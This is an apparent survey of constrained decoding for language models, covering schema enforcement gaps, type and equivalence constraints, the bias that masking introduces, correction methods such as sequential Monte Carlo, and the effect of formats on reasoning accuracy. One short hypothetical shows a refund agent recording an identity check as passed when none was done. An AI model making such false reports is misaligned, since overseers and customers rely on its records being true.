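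### What an engine accepts and what it enforces

Applications commonly describe their output formats in JSON Schema, which can list an object's fields, mark some as required and set conditions, such as a minimum value for a number. A decoding engine translates the schema into a grammar or automaton, and it can enforce only the conditions it translates.

*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp, XGrammar, and the OpenAI and Gemini services on about 10,000 schemas from real applications and on the official JSON Schema test suite. The tests measure how efficiently each system generates valid output, how many kinds of constraint it covers and how good the outputs are. They revealed gaps in the existing systems.

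An engine can accept a schema without enforcing all of it. Suppose a schema requires all order numbers in a list to be different, and the engine has no translation for this condition. Rejecting the schema would alert the user to the problem, but if the engine accepts it and ignores the condition, the output will have the right fields but may contain duplicates. An engine's declared coverage is the number of schemas it accepts. Measuring its actual coverage requires generating outputs and testing them with a separate validator. Applications that rely on unusual conditions should also validate the outputs they receive.

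Commercial providers apply the mask on their own servers, so customers can use only the constraints that the provider's interface accepts. In *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation*, Chen, Babikian and Hernández López (2026) wanted to apply grammars and their own checks during generation. They write that GPT-5.5's interface accepts only JSON schemas as constraints, so they tested that model only without constraints.

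A guarantee that output will fit a schema cannot cover records that the length limit cuts off. Refusals are also a problem when the mask allows only text that fits the schema. Unless the provider returns refusals separately, the model can refuse only inside one of the fields, where a program may mistake the refusal for data.

### Types in unfinished programs

A context-free grammar cannot, in general, ensure that a program declares a variable before using it or passes arguments of the right type to a function. Programming languages check these rules with a type system. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) reports that in TypeScript programs written by several open models, 94 percent of compilation errors came from failed type checks and 6 percent from syntax.

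In one example, a program has converted a string to a number called `num` and continues with `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` expects a string.

| Next characters | Grammar alone | Grammar and types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | reject | reject | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accept | reject | there is no variable called `number` |
| `()` | accept | reject | `num` is a number, not a function |
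| `, 10)` | accept | reject | the first argument is a number, not a text |
| `.toString()` | accept | accept | this turns the number into a text |

The model CodeLlama 34B chose `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With the type constraint, it chose `.toString()`.

An ordinary compiler cannot make these decisions, because it checks only complete programs. Mündler and colleagues built an automaton that constructs the program's syntax tree as it reads and records the variables declared so far, their types and the type required at the current position. When an expression has the wrong type, the software searches a graph, with types as nodes and operations as edges, for a path to the right type. In `parseInt(num`, for example, `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires a text. The member `toString` leads from "number" to "function that returns a text", and calling this function leads to "text",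 so the code can still become valid.

Mündler and colleagues prove that this check is sound, so every program the decoder finishes is well-typed, within the part of TypeScript that the software supports. The decoder draws a token and checks it, rather than testing the whole vocabulary. If the token is invalid, the decoder sets its probability to zero and draws again. This gives the same probabilities as a mask and usually takes only a few checks.

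On two standard sets of programming tasks, with models of 2 to 34 billion parameters, the constraint cut compilation errors by more than half, both when the models wrote new code and when they translated code from another language. The share of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 percent of its previous value. When the models repaired code that did not compile, the number of correct repairs rose by 37 percent on average.

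The automaton is specific to type rules. ChopChop, a framework by Nagy and colleagues, lets users supply their own rules. A user writes a grammar and one or more "pruners", functions that take a set of possible programs and remove the forbidden ones. Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and the model has written `1+2`. ChopChop first works out what this text can become. The 2 is either a complete number or the start of a longer one. A plus sign as the next token would complete the 2 and leave an even number in the sum, so ChopChop rejects it. ChopChop accepts another 2, because the text can still become `1+221`.

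Infinitely many programs can start with `1+2`, but a short description that refers to itself can cover them all, just as "a sum is a number, or a sum followed by a plus sign and a number" covers all sums. The pruners work on this description, and ChopChop then checks whether any program is left. No algorithm can answer this question for every rule, so a pruner may keep programs it should remove.

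Type rules are such a case. Nagy and colleagues explain that their descriptions cannot represent exactly the set of well-typed programs, so their pruner keeps every well-typed program and some ill-typed ones. Their check on unfinished programs is therefore complete but not sound, and a test of the finished program catches the remaining errors. They compared four decoders on 72 TypeScript tasks at five sampling temperatures, or 360 attempts per model. The table shows how many programs compiled.

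| Decoder | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| Grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| ChopChop with type rules | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| Tool by Mündler and colleagues | 337 | 351 | 347 |

Across all three models, ChopChop reduced failures from 299 to 148. The grammar alone increased failures to 429, because it covers only a small part of TypeScript and blocks many programs that would have compiled. The tool by Mündler and colleagues supports more of the language, which explains its better results, especially at high temperatures, where models tend to use unsupported features despite instructions not to. All three models are small and date from 2023, so the gains may be smaller for current models.

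Some failures persist because of choices the model made earlier in the program. In one case, CodeLlama declared a variable as constant and later began generating code to change it in a loop. The type rules block the change, but the declaration was valid when it was written, and the decoder does not go back that far to revise it. In such cases the model often adds blank space, comments or useless code until time runs out. The checks also slow generation. For CodeLlama 13B on these tasks, they added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to the 81 milliseconds the model itself needed on the same older graphics processors.

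### Equivalence and safe execution

Type rules permit programs that do something other than what the user wanted. When the task is to rewrite an existing program, a decoder can enforce the much stronger requirement that the new program compute the same result. Nagy and colleagues give ChopChop a list of algebraic rules, such as x + y = y + x, and a data structure that compactly stores the programs these rules can produce from the original. ChopChop then allows only text that can still become one of those programs. The check on unfinished text is sound and complete for this requirement, but only with respect to equivalences that the list can prove. Among 600 outputs from decoders without the requirement, a manual check found 8 that could be considered equivalent although the list did not prove it.

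The test had ten rewriting tasks in a small made-up language. When the prompt asked only for the program, none of 150 attempts succeeded without constraints or with the grammar alone, whereas 118 succeeded with the equivalence rule. When the prompt told the models to mark where the code begins and ends, 26 succeeded without constraints, 39 with the grammar alone and 124 with the equivalence rule. Part of the gain therefore comes from preventing the models from adding explanations. The grammar alone could not prevent this, because it allows any row of words as a series of function calls. Under that grammar, CodeLlama 7B's output "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable" is a valid program. The equivalence rule excludes it because it consists of undefined names.

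Other errors depend on the values a program will meet when it runs. The following piece of C code compiles:

`int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

But the memory allocation in the first statement can fail, leaving `x` a null pointer that the program must not use, and `num` may be zero. No later line can repair either error. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) blocks such code during generation, using rules that cover null pointers, division by zero and uninitialized variables.

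Maghera and colleagues use attribute grammars, which Donald Knuth introduced in 1968. An attribute grammar attaches information to each node of the syntax tree and gives rules for computing it. For example, the type of a sum follows from the types of its two parts, and the list of declared variables passes from one statement to the next. An unfinished program's tree lacks some nodes, so the researchers put a placeholder in each gap and translate the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make formulas true, then checks whether the gaps can be filled without breaking the rules. In one test program, the line `assert(arr);` stops execution if the pointer `arr` is null, so the decoder later allows `arr[`. When the researchers removed the line, the decoder rejected the bracket.

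Maghera and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete if the solver always finds the answer, and they checked the core of the proof with a proof assistant. Real solvers sometimes run out of time. The decoder can then reject the token, which is safe but may exclude valid programs, or accept it provisionally, since a later check may resolve the question. The experiment used provisional acceptance and ran CodeLlama 13B on 77 C tasks, with a limit of five seconds per check. Between 22 and 25 percent of the checks hit the limit. Rejections typically took 1 or 2 milliseconds, but confirming that a program could still become valid took between 1.1 and 2 seconds. They do not report error counts with and without the rules, so the experiment shows that the checks can work but not how much they help. Their rules also lack a full model of memory and cannot rule out memory errors in general.

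### Checking at the end of a unit

How long a check takes depends less on the program's length than on where the program stops. After `arr[i`, the letter `i` may be the whole index or the start of `i + 1` or `ilist[0]`, and the solver has to consider every possibility. Once the statement is complete, it has only one reading, so the check is quick. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking at the end of each statement is more practical than checking at every token. If such a check fails, however, the decoder must go back and rewrite the statement, which their software could not yet do.

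Chen and colleagues check complete units and go back when a check fails. They work with small special-purpose languages, such as one for questions about pictures, in which "What color is the cube?" becomes a chain of four steps: take all objects, keep the cubes, check that there is exactly one, and look up its colour. A grammar can enforce the notation for steps and the links between them, but it cannot ensure that the links form no circle or that the colour lookup receives one object rather than a set. A metamodel and 17 additional rules express these requirements. The metamodel describes the kinds of elements in a language and how they may connect.

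A mask enforces the grammar token by token. Whenever the model completes a step or a link, the software adds it to a graph, and a solver checks whether the graph can still be extended into a valid one. If not, the decoder returns to the last accepted step or link and samples again. After 50 failed attempts, the decoder enforces only the grammar, so a complete output always follows the grammar but may break the rules the solver checks.

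Chen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that their decoder never scores lower than grammar-constrained decoding with the same random seed. The proof assumes that the solver rejects only graphs that no later output could fix, that scores are never negative, and that outputs that break the rules score zero. The two decoders produce the same output unless the solver rejects a unit, in which case the grammar-only output breaks the rules and scores zero. In 5,400 comparisons on the picture questions, their decoder scored lower once, because a very large number caused a solver error.

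The table shows the percentage of programs for picture questions that obeyed all the rules.

| Model | No constraint | Grammar only | Grammar and metamodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5.3 | 5.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.1 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.0 | 60.3 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8 | 58.2 | 77.0 |

For the largest model, the share of programs that broke a rule fell from 41.8 percent with the grammar alone to 23.0 percent with the metamodel added. Without constraints, 82.9 percent of GPT-5.5's programs were valid, a higher share than for any constrained model in the table, but about one in six was still invalid. Averaged over four languages and six models, adding the metamodel raised the share of valid programs by 8 percentage points over the grammar alone.

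Most of the extra time goes into rewriting rejected units. On the picture questions, the smallest model took about seven times as long as with the grammar alone, and the largest took less than twice as long. On a simpler task, building taxonomies, the largest model took 11.8 seconds per output instead of 11.2.

### Valid output with false content

Llama 3.3 wrote a program that obeyed all the rules for 77.0 percent of the picture questions, but only 65.7 percent of its programs gave the right answer. So about 11 percent were valid but answered the question wrongly, for instance by looking up the colour of a different object. No rule in the metamodel excludes such programs, because the rules do not refer to the question.

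A record can fit its schema and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measures both whether the record fits its schema and whether its values are correct. It also cites ExtractBench, a test with 35 PDF documents and 12,867 labelled fields, on which frontier models had a field-level pass rate of only 4.6 percent.

Suppose the shop's agent must fill in a record before it pays a refund. The schema requires an order number, an amount and a true-or-false field for the identity check. The customer asked for 20 euros back and never went through an identity check, and the agent writes:

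`{"order": 1182, "refund": {"amount": 20, "currency": "EUR"}, "identity_checked": true}`

A decoder that enforces this schema would allow the record, because the brackets match, every field is present and every value has the right type. But the last value is not true of the customer. To detect this, the software would have to compare the record with a log of what the identity tool returned.

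## How masking changes the model's probabilities

Masking makes every finished output valid, but it also changes how probable the valid outputs are relative to each other. To measure this change, researchers compare masking with a simple procedure: sample from the unconstrained model again and again, and keep only the outputs that satisfy the constraint. This is rejection sampling. It returns an output y with probability

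p(y | C) = p(y) · 1[y satisfies C] / Z

Here C is the constraint and Z is the satisfaction probability, the sum of p(y) over all outputs that satisfy C. If the model assigns one valid output twice the probability of another, conditioning on C preserves that ratio. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this conditional distribution the target for constrained generation.

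Rejection sampling draws exactly from the target distribution, but it can be slow. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that it needs 1/Z attempts per valid output on average, where Z is the probability that an attempt is valid. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test scripts for the SQLite database. Only 2 of 500 outputs fitted the grammar, which works out to about 250 attempts per valid script.

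### A two-token example

Suppose every output has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The model then picks a valid ending with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

| First token | Probability | Valid ending follows | Both together | Share after conditioning | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9.1% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 90.9% | 10% |

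Z is 0.009 + 0.090 = 0.099, and dividing each product by Z gives the shares after conditioning. The mask, however, allows both first tokens because each has a valid ending, so A keeps its probability of 0.9. At the second step, the software removes the invalid endings and divides the probability of each valid ending by their total. This multiplies the probabilities of the valid endings by 100 after A, but by only 1.11 after B. Most masked outputs therefore start with A, although without the mask the model rarely produces a valid output that starts with A.

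Park and colleagues observed the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral to "generate a binary string that ends with a 1", which it does about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. Under the mask, only 30 percent of the outputs ended in 1. The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the grammar allows only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the model gives all 32 five-digit strings the same probability. The grammar accepts 17 of them, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

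### Future validity

To sample from the target one token at a time, the decoder needs the probability of each next token given that the whole output will be valid. Let Φ(text) be the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from this text, ends with a valid output. The probability that the next token is yₜ and that the output also turns out valid is p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) · Φ(y₁…yₜ). Dividing by the probability that the output turns out valid at all gives

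p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, C) = p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) · Φ(y₁…yₜ) / Φ(y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Before the first token, Φ equals Z. In the example, Φ(A) is 0.01 and Φ(B) is 0.9. Park and colleagues call this quantity expected future grammaticality, and Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) call it future validity in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. Masking replaces future validity with 1 for every token that has a valid continuation, however improbable. Nie and colleagues prove that masking is exact if and only if all allowed tokens at a step have the same future validity. In the binary grammar, this holds after a first 1 if the model always writes five digits, because every continuation is then valid.

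The bias is also small if the model nearly always satisfies the constraint on its own. At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their sum, which is at most 1, so a valid output never becomes less probable than it was under the unconstrained model. The total variation distance between the masked distribution and the target is therefore at most 1 − Z. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outputs, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In the two-token example, the distance is 0.81. For a model that follows the format 99 percent of the time, it is at most 0.01, so it helps to describe the format in the prompt as well as enforce it.

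Nie and colleagues measured distances between 0.17 and 0.68 for Qwen3-8B on JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts. For strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep, the distance was 0.996. Without a mask, the model would have produced such a string about once in ten million attempts. These languages are small enough to compute the target exactly, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary schemas. They also show that speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, does not remove the bias, because it reproduces whichever distribution the software gives it, including a masked one.

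### Why the exact correction is hard

Computing future validity directly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token continuations. Even the probability that a text ends in the word "love" is intractable to compute, as *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes.

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing Z is #P-hard even when the constraint only fixes the length of the text, which a finite automaton can easily check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which there is no known fast method. They construct a language model that writes m random bits, one for each variable in a formula. The model stops there if the bits make the formula true, and otherwise writes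 one more symbol and then stops. The probability that it stops right after the m bits is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so a method for computing this probability would also count the solutions.

This is a worst-case result about all models whose next-token probabilities are quick to compute, so it doesn't prove that Z is hard to compute for any particular trained model. It does show that a simple constraint is not enough to make the problem easy. With a Markov chain, as Pachet and Roy note, an algorithm could work backwards through the chain and the automaton together. But a language model's next token can depend on the entire text so far. Complicated grammars add a separate difficulty. Nie and colleagues prove that exact future validity is #P-hard for general context-free grammars even if the model ignores context.

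Training a new model cannot solve the problem in general either. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, unless P equals NP, some efficient models and efficiently checkable constraints have a conditional distribution that no efficient autoregressive model can match. In these cases, an efficient autoregressive model cannot even produce exactly the right set of outputs. Practical methods therefore approximate the conditional distribution.

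### Learning from earlier outputs

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, improves its estimates of future validity with every output it generates for a prompt:

1. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every text that can still become valid, which is the same as masking.
2. It generates an output, choosing each token with a probability proportional to the model's probability times the current estimate.
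3. It goes back through the output from the end and sets the estimate for each beginning to the sum, over all next tokens, of the token's probability times the estimate for the longer text. Forbidden tokens count as 0.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3.

In the two-token example, suppose the first output starts with A. ASAp then records that the model gives the invalid endings after A a total probability of 0.99, and lowers its estimate for A to 0.01. The estimate for B is still 1, so the next output starts with B with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or 92 percent. Once ASAp has also generated an output that starts with B, both estimates are exact.

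With longer outputs, the algorithm has far more beginnings to explore. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of outputs grows, provided the model rarely writes extremely long texts. All finished outputs are valid, but accuracy is not guaranteed after any given number of them. Users who need just one output must still generate many to benefit from the method, because the first one comes from ordinary masking.

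Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs per task from Mistral-7B. On a task asking for a formula about 4-bit numbers, ASAp produced 1,588 correct solutions and masking produced 12. On another task, ASAp produced 69 correct solutions and masking produced 363, because masking happened to favour the most probable answer. On some tasks, ASAp had barely moved towards the target after 2,000 outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 ASAp outputs on the SQLite task were further from the target than masked outputs. They measured the distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ.

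### Weighting and resampling

Another approach is to generate several masked outputs and correct their probabilities afterwards. At each step, the tokens the mask allows have some total probability under the model. The product of these totals over all steps is the output's importance weight, which equals its probability under the model divided by its probability under masking. In the example, outputs with A have a weight of 1 · 0.01 and outputs with B have a weight of 1 · 0.9. Out of 100 masked outputs, about 90 start with A and have a combined weight of 0.9, while 10 start with B and have a combined weight of 9. B's corrected probability is therefore 9/9.9, or 91 percent, which is the right value. The average weight is 0.099, which is Z, so it also estimates the satisfaction probability, which is itself useful when checking a model's behaviour.

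Weighting the outputs can fail badly when there are few of them. The chance that ten masked outputs all start with A is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and B then gets zero probability however they are weighted.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation, which reduces the time spent on unpromising texts. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed it for steering language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023). It requires about as much computation as beam search. The algorithm keeps several unfinished texts, called particles. It adds a token to each particle under the mask and multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability of the tokens the mask allowed. When it resamples, it draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, so texts with high weights tend to multiply and those with low weights tend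 to disappear.

Loula and colleagues also multiply the weights by the results of checks that would be too slow to run on every possible token, such as running unfinished code on a test case. Under mild conditions, the weighted outputs converge to the target as the number of particles grows. With a fixed number, they are still biased, and generating N particles takes up to N times as much computation as generating one text. In tests on writing Python code and database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules, small open models using this method outperformed models more than eight times larger. The method also needed between a fifth and a tenth as many particles as methods that apply the constraints only at the end. Loula and colleagues also estimated how far each method's outputs were from the target, and the best-performing methods came closest.

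### Sampling without a full mask

The weights require the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. A full mask provides it, but some checks have no fast way of building one and would have to run on more than 100,000 tokens. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid this by checking only the tokens they draw, as Mündler and colleagues do for type rules, and add a second round of draws to estimate the total:

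1. Draw tokens, removing each forbidden one, until an allowed token comes up. This becomes the next token of the text.
2. Add up the original probabilities of the tokens removed so far and call the sum ψ.
3. Keep drawing from the remaining tokens in the same way until an allowed token comes up again. It may be the same one.
4. Let n be the number of forbidden tokens removed in both rounds. The estimate of the total allowed probability is (1 − ψ) / (n + 1).

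Suppose one allowed token has probability 0.4 and one forbidden token has probability 0.6. With probability 0.16, the algorithm draws the allowed token twice and estimates 1. With probability 0.24, it removes the forbidden token in the second round and estimates 1/2. With probability 0.6, it removes the forbidden token in the first round and estimates 0.4/2 = 0.2. The average estimate is 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.4, the allowed token's true probability.

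Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average. The chosen token has the same distribution as under a full mask, so the algorithm on its own has the same bias as masking. It removes the bias only when used within sequential Monte Carlo, and only in the limit of many particles. The total it estimates is for a single step, not Z for the whole output.

The number of checks depends mainly on the forbidden tokens that are each about as probable as all the allowed tokens combined. The first round removes a forbidden token x with probability p(x) / (p(x) + T), where T is the total allowed probability. If T is 0.5 and the other 0.5 is spread evenly over 100,000 forbidden tokens, the algorithm removes only about one token on average. In the worst case, it removes every forbidden token before it finds an allowed one. Lipkin and colleagues report that the algorithm typically needs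 orders of magnitude fewer checks than a full mask, and that it saves more checks with better models because they give forbidden tokens less probability.

### Revising a valid output

Markov-chain Monte Carlo starts with one masked output and revises it repeatedly. In Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' version, each step picks a position in the current output w, keeps the text before it and generates the rest again under the mask. The new output w′ replaces the old one with probability

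min(1, p(w′) · q(w | w′) / (p(w) · q(w′ | w)))

where q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current output is w. The formula compares two target probabilities, both of which contain the unknown Z, so Z cancels out.

In the two-token example, suppose each step regenerates the entire output. The algorithm accepts every move from A to B, but only one in 90 from B to A. The share of outputs that start with A then falls from 90 percent to 34 percent after ten steps, 17 percent after twenty, and eventually 9 percent.

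Every intermediate output is valid, so the user can stop at any time. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distance to the target never increases and shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, as long as each step has some chance of restarting from the beginning. They do not say how many steps are enough for an arbitrary model and grammar. The steps for one output must run in sequence, and each requires a full or partial generation. To choose where each step starts regenerating, the researchers tried picking positions uniformly, favouring those where the model was uncertain, and always restarting from the beginning. They used the outputs as starting inputs for fuzzing, which tests software with many generated inputs, and reached more of the tested programs' code than with outputs from masking or ASAp. Fuzzing needs varied inputs, so a distorted distribution matters more there than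 in an application that needs just one valid record.

### Surrogate models

Exact calculation becomes possible if one replaces the language model with a simpler one. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, it writes a token with a probability that depends only on its current hidden state, and then moves to another hidden state. Together with the state of a deterministic automaton, the hidden state determines the probability of a valid ending. If F_k(h, s) is this probability with k tokens left, hidden state h and automaton state s, then

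F_k(h, s) = Σ_v e(v | h) · Σ_h′ a(h′ | h) · F_{k−1}(h′, next state after reading v in s)

where e gives the probabilities of the tokens and a those of the moves. F₀ is 1 for accepting states of the automaton and 0 for all others. Dang and Ermon's algorithm for diffusion models works backwards in the same way, but there the positions are independent within a round, so no hidden states are necessary.

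The decoder uses the result in place of the true future validity. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the general approach, in which the surrogate evaluates the constraint and the language model provides the quality of the text. The output always satisfies the constraint, because the decoder gives zero probability to tokens that cannot lead to a valid ending. How close the distribution comes to the target depends on the surrogate, and generating more outputs does not reduce the surrogate's errors. Ctrl-G combined TULU2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a 2-billion-parameter hidden Markov model. It beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both much larger but long outdated, at inserting text under logical constraints.

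*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such a surrogate to propose promising tokens in sequential Monte Carlo. The weights correct the surrogate's errors, so the outputs converge to the target as the number of particles grows. The method also accepts nondeterministic automata, which Ctrl-G does not. For a database-query grammar, the nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, while the construction of the deterministic one ran out of memory.

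On 1,000 function-calling tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, the largest surrogate reached 70.5 percent accuracy with 4 particles and 71.6 percent with 16. Ordinary masks reached 69.7 percent with 16. All of the surrogate's outputs fitted the format within the 128-token limit, compared with 95.3 percent for ordinary masks with 4 particles. On database queries, the surrogate did worse than ordinary masks with one particle (56.2 percent against 59.8) but better with eight (69.1 against 67.2). Generation with a surrogate took 3 to 10 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, depending on the surrogate's size, and training the surrogate took 2 to 5 GPU hours.

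Özgü and colleagues train a much smaller model that predicts only future validity, from the parser's state and the candidate token. On 4-bit formula tasks and database queries, its KL divergence from the target was up to 113 times lower than that of masking, with almost no extra time per output. It was also up to 235 times lower than ASAp's, though they limited ASAp to 100 outputs per grammar. The method is not guaranteed to converge, and errors matter most when valid endings are rare. Nie and colleagues prove that if every estimate of future validity is within δ of the truth, the distance to the target at that step is at most δ / (Φ̄ − δ), where Φ̄ is the average future validity under masking. In the two-token example, Φ̄ is 0.099, so an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.11, but an error of 0.05 gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing.

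### Training under the mask

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model instead of changing the decoder. For each training input, the model generates three outputs by sampling under the mask and one by beam search. Training doesn't need correct answers, because a frozen copy of the original model gives each output two scores: how probable the output is given the input, and how probable the input is given the output. The second score penalises generic outputs that lose information. Training raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others for the same input, while keeping the model close to the original.

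The scores use the probabilities before masking. In the two-token example, a valid output with A has a total probability of 0.9 with the mask but 0.009 without it, so scoring with the masked probability would hide the problem that training is meant to correct.

The mask still guarantees validity, but the method does not converge to the conditional target, because it trains for a different goal. Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, it scored 9.8 points higher on average than greedy masked decoding of the original model. The table compares its scores with those of other methods for the smallest model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both sampling methods used ten particles and also scored how well the output matched the input.

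| Method | Generation cost | Translation into sign-language glosses | Finding names in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy masked decoding | 1 | 0.339 | 0.434 |
| Beam search under the mask | about 3 | 0.380 | 0.586 |
| Importance weighting | about 10 | 0.302 | 0.511 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | about 10 | 0.236 | 0.578 |
| GrammarRL | 1, plus training | 0.554 | 0.577 |

On glosses, the two methods designed to approximate the conditional distribution did worse than greedy decoding, so sampling more faithfully from that distribution does not always give a better answer. On a third task, classifying scientific abstracts, importance weighting scored higher than GrammarRL (0.442 against 0.400). With the largest model, beam search without training was better than GrammarRL at finding names (0.857 against 0.787). GrammarRL must also be retrained whenever the grammar changes, which makes it impractical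 for applications that send a different schema with each request.

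## Effects of output constraints on answer accuracy

Distorted probabilities are only one reason a model might answer worse when it has to follow a format. Formatting instructions in the prompt may distract the model from the task. The format may leave no room for reasoning, or require the answer before the reasoning. The scoring software may also fail to count correct answers that it cannot parse. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether formats make models reason worse, largely because many experiments change several of these factors at once.

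### The first experiments

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on three reasoning tasks: school mathematics, tracking shuffled objects, and joining the last letters of several words. They compared free-text answers with three ways of getting formatted ones: instructing the model to use a format such as JSON, using the provider's JSON mode (which they assumed works by masking), and making a second call to convert a free-text answer. JSON mode usually did worst, instructions did somewhat better, and conversion almost matched free text. They concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

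The paper's own data suggest a simpler explanation for part of the loss. In the last-letter task, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode replies put the answer field before the reasons field, so the model had to answer before it could reason. In tests of GPT-4o mini that included a newer mode enforcing an exact schema, the strictest format also did not have the lowest accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent.

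| Task | Free text | Instructions only | JSON mode | Exact schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Last letters | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

The exact schema beat JSON mode on every task. Its lead over plain instructions is no clearer than the variation between prompt wordings.

### Formats without room for reasoning

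A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential computing steps before it writes a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove that an output format can prevent it from doing so. In their example, the model must decide whether a path leads from point s to point t in a network of one-way links. A grammar that allows only the answer, yes or no, makes the model respond in a single step, with no room for intermediate results.

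Earlier work had shown that such a step can be computed by a threshold circuit, which is built from simple gates and has a depth that does not grow with the input. The problems these circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. The path problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, and most experts believe the two classes differ. If they do, no language model of this kind can solve the path problem for networks of every size when it may write only the answer. The proof covers every grammar that allows only a finite set of outputs.

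The limit disappears when the model can write intermediate steps. For every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a language model that can simulate it by writing one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar so that a valid output consists of reasoning followed by an answer in the original format. Their decoder, CRANE, leaves the reasoning unconstrained and applies the mask only to the answer. In one example, the task was to write a formula for the price of a hired vehicle. The mask alone produced a well-formed but wrong formula, free reasoning produced one with a syntax error, and CRANE produced the right one. On two sets of symbolic reasoning tasks, CRANE's accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of the other methods tested.

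The theorem shows what some model could compute, but a given trained model may still fail to compute it. The theorem also does not apply to a JSON format with an unlimited text field for reasoning before the answer, because that format allows infinitely many outputs.

Experiments confirm that leaving out the reasoning can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 hard competition mathematics problems. It solved 56 percent in free text, 59 percent in JSON with a reasoning field, and 17 percent in JSON with only an answer field. GPT-4o mini solved 60 percent in free text but only 10 percent when forced to reply with a function call, because it then wrote the function's arguments without any reasoning. When the function call was optional, it used it for only 8 of the 100 problems and solved 57 percent.

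### The request for a format

A format can reduce accuracy even when it leaves room for reasoning. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of the prompt from that of the mask by running the same formatting prompts with and without a mask. It tested six open-weight and four closed models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a section for reasoning before the answer. The table shows average free-text accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points.

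| Model | Free text | Format request | Request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
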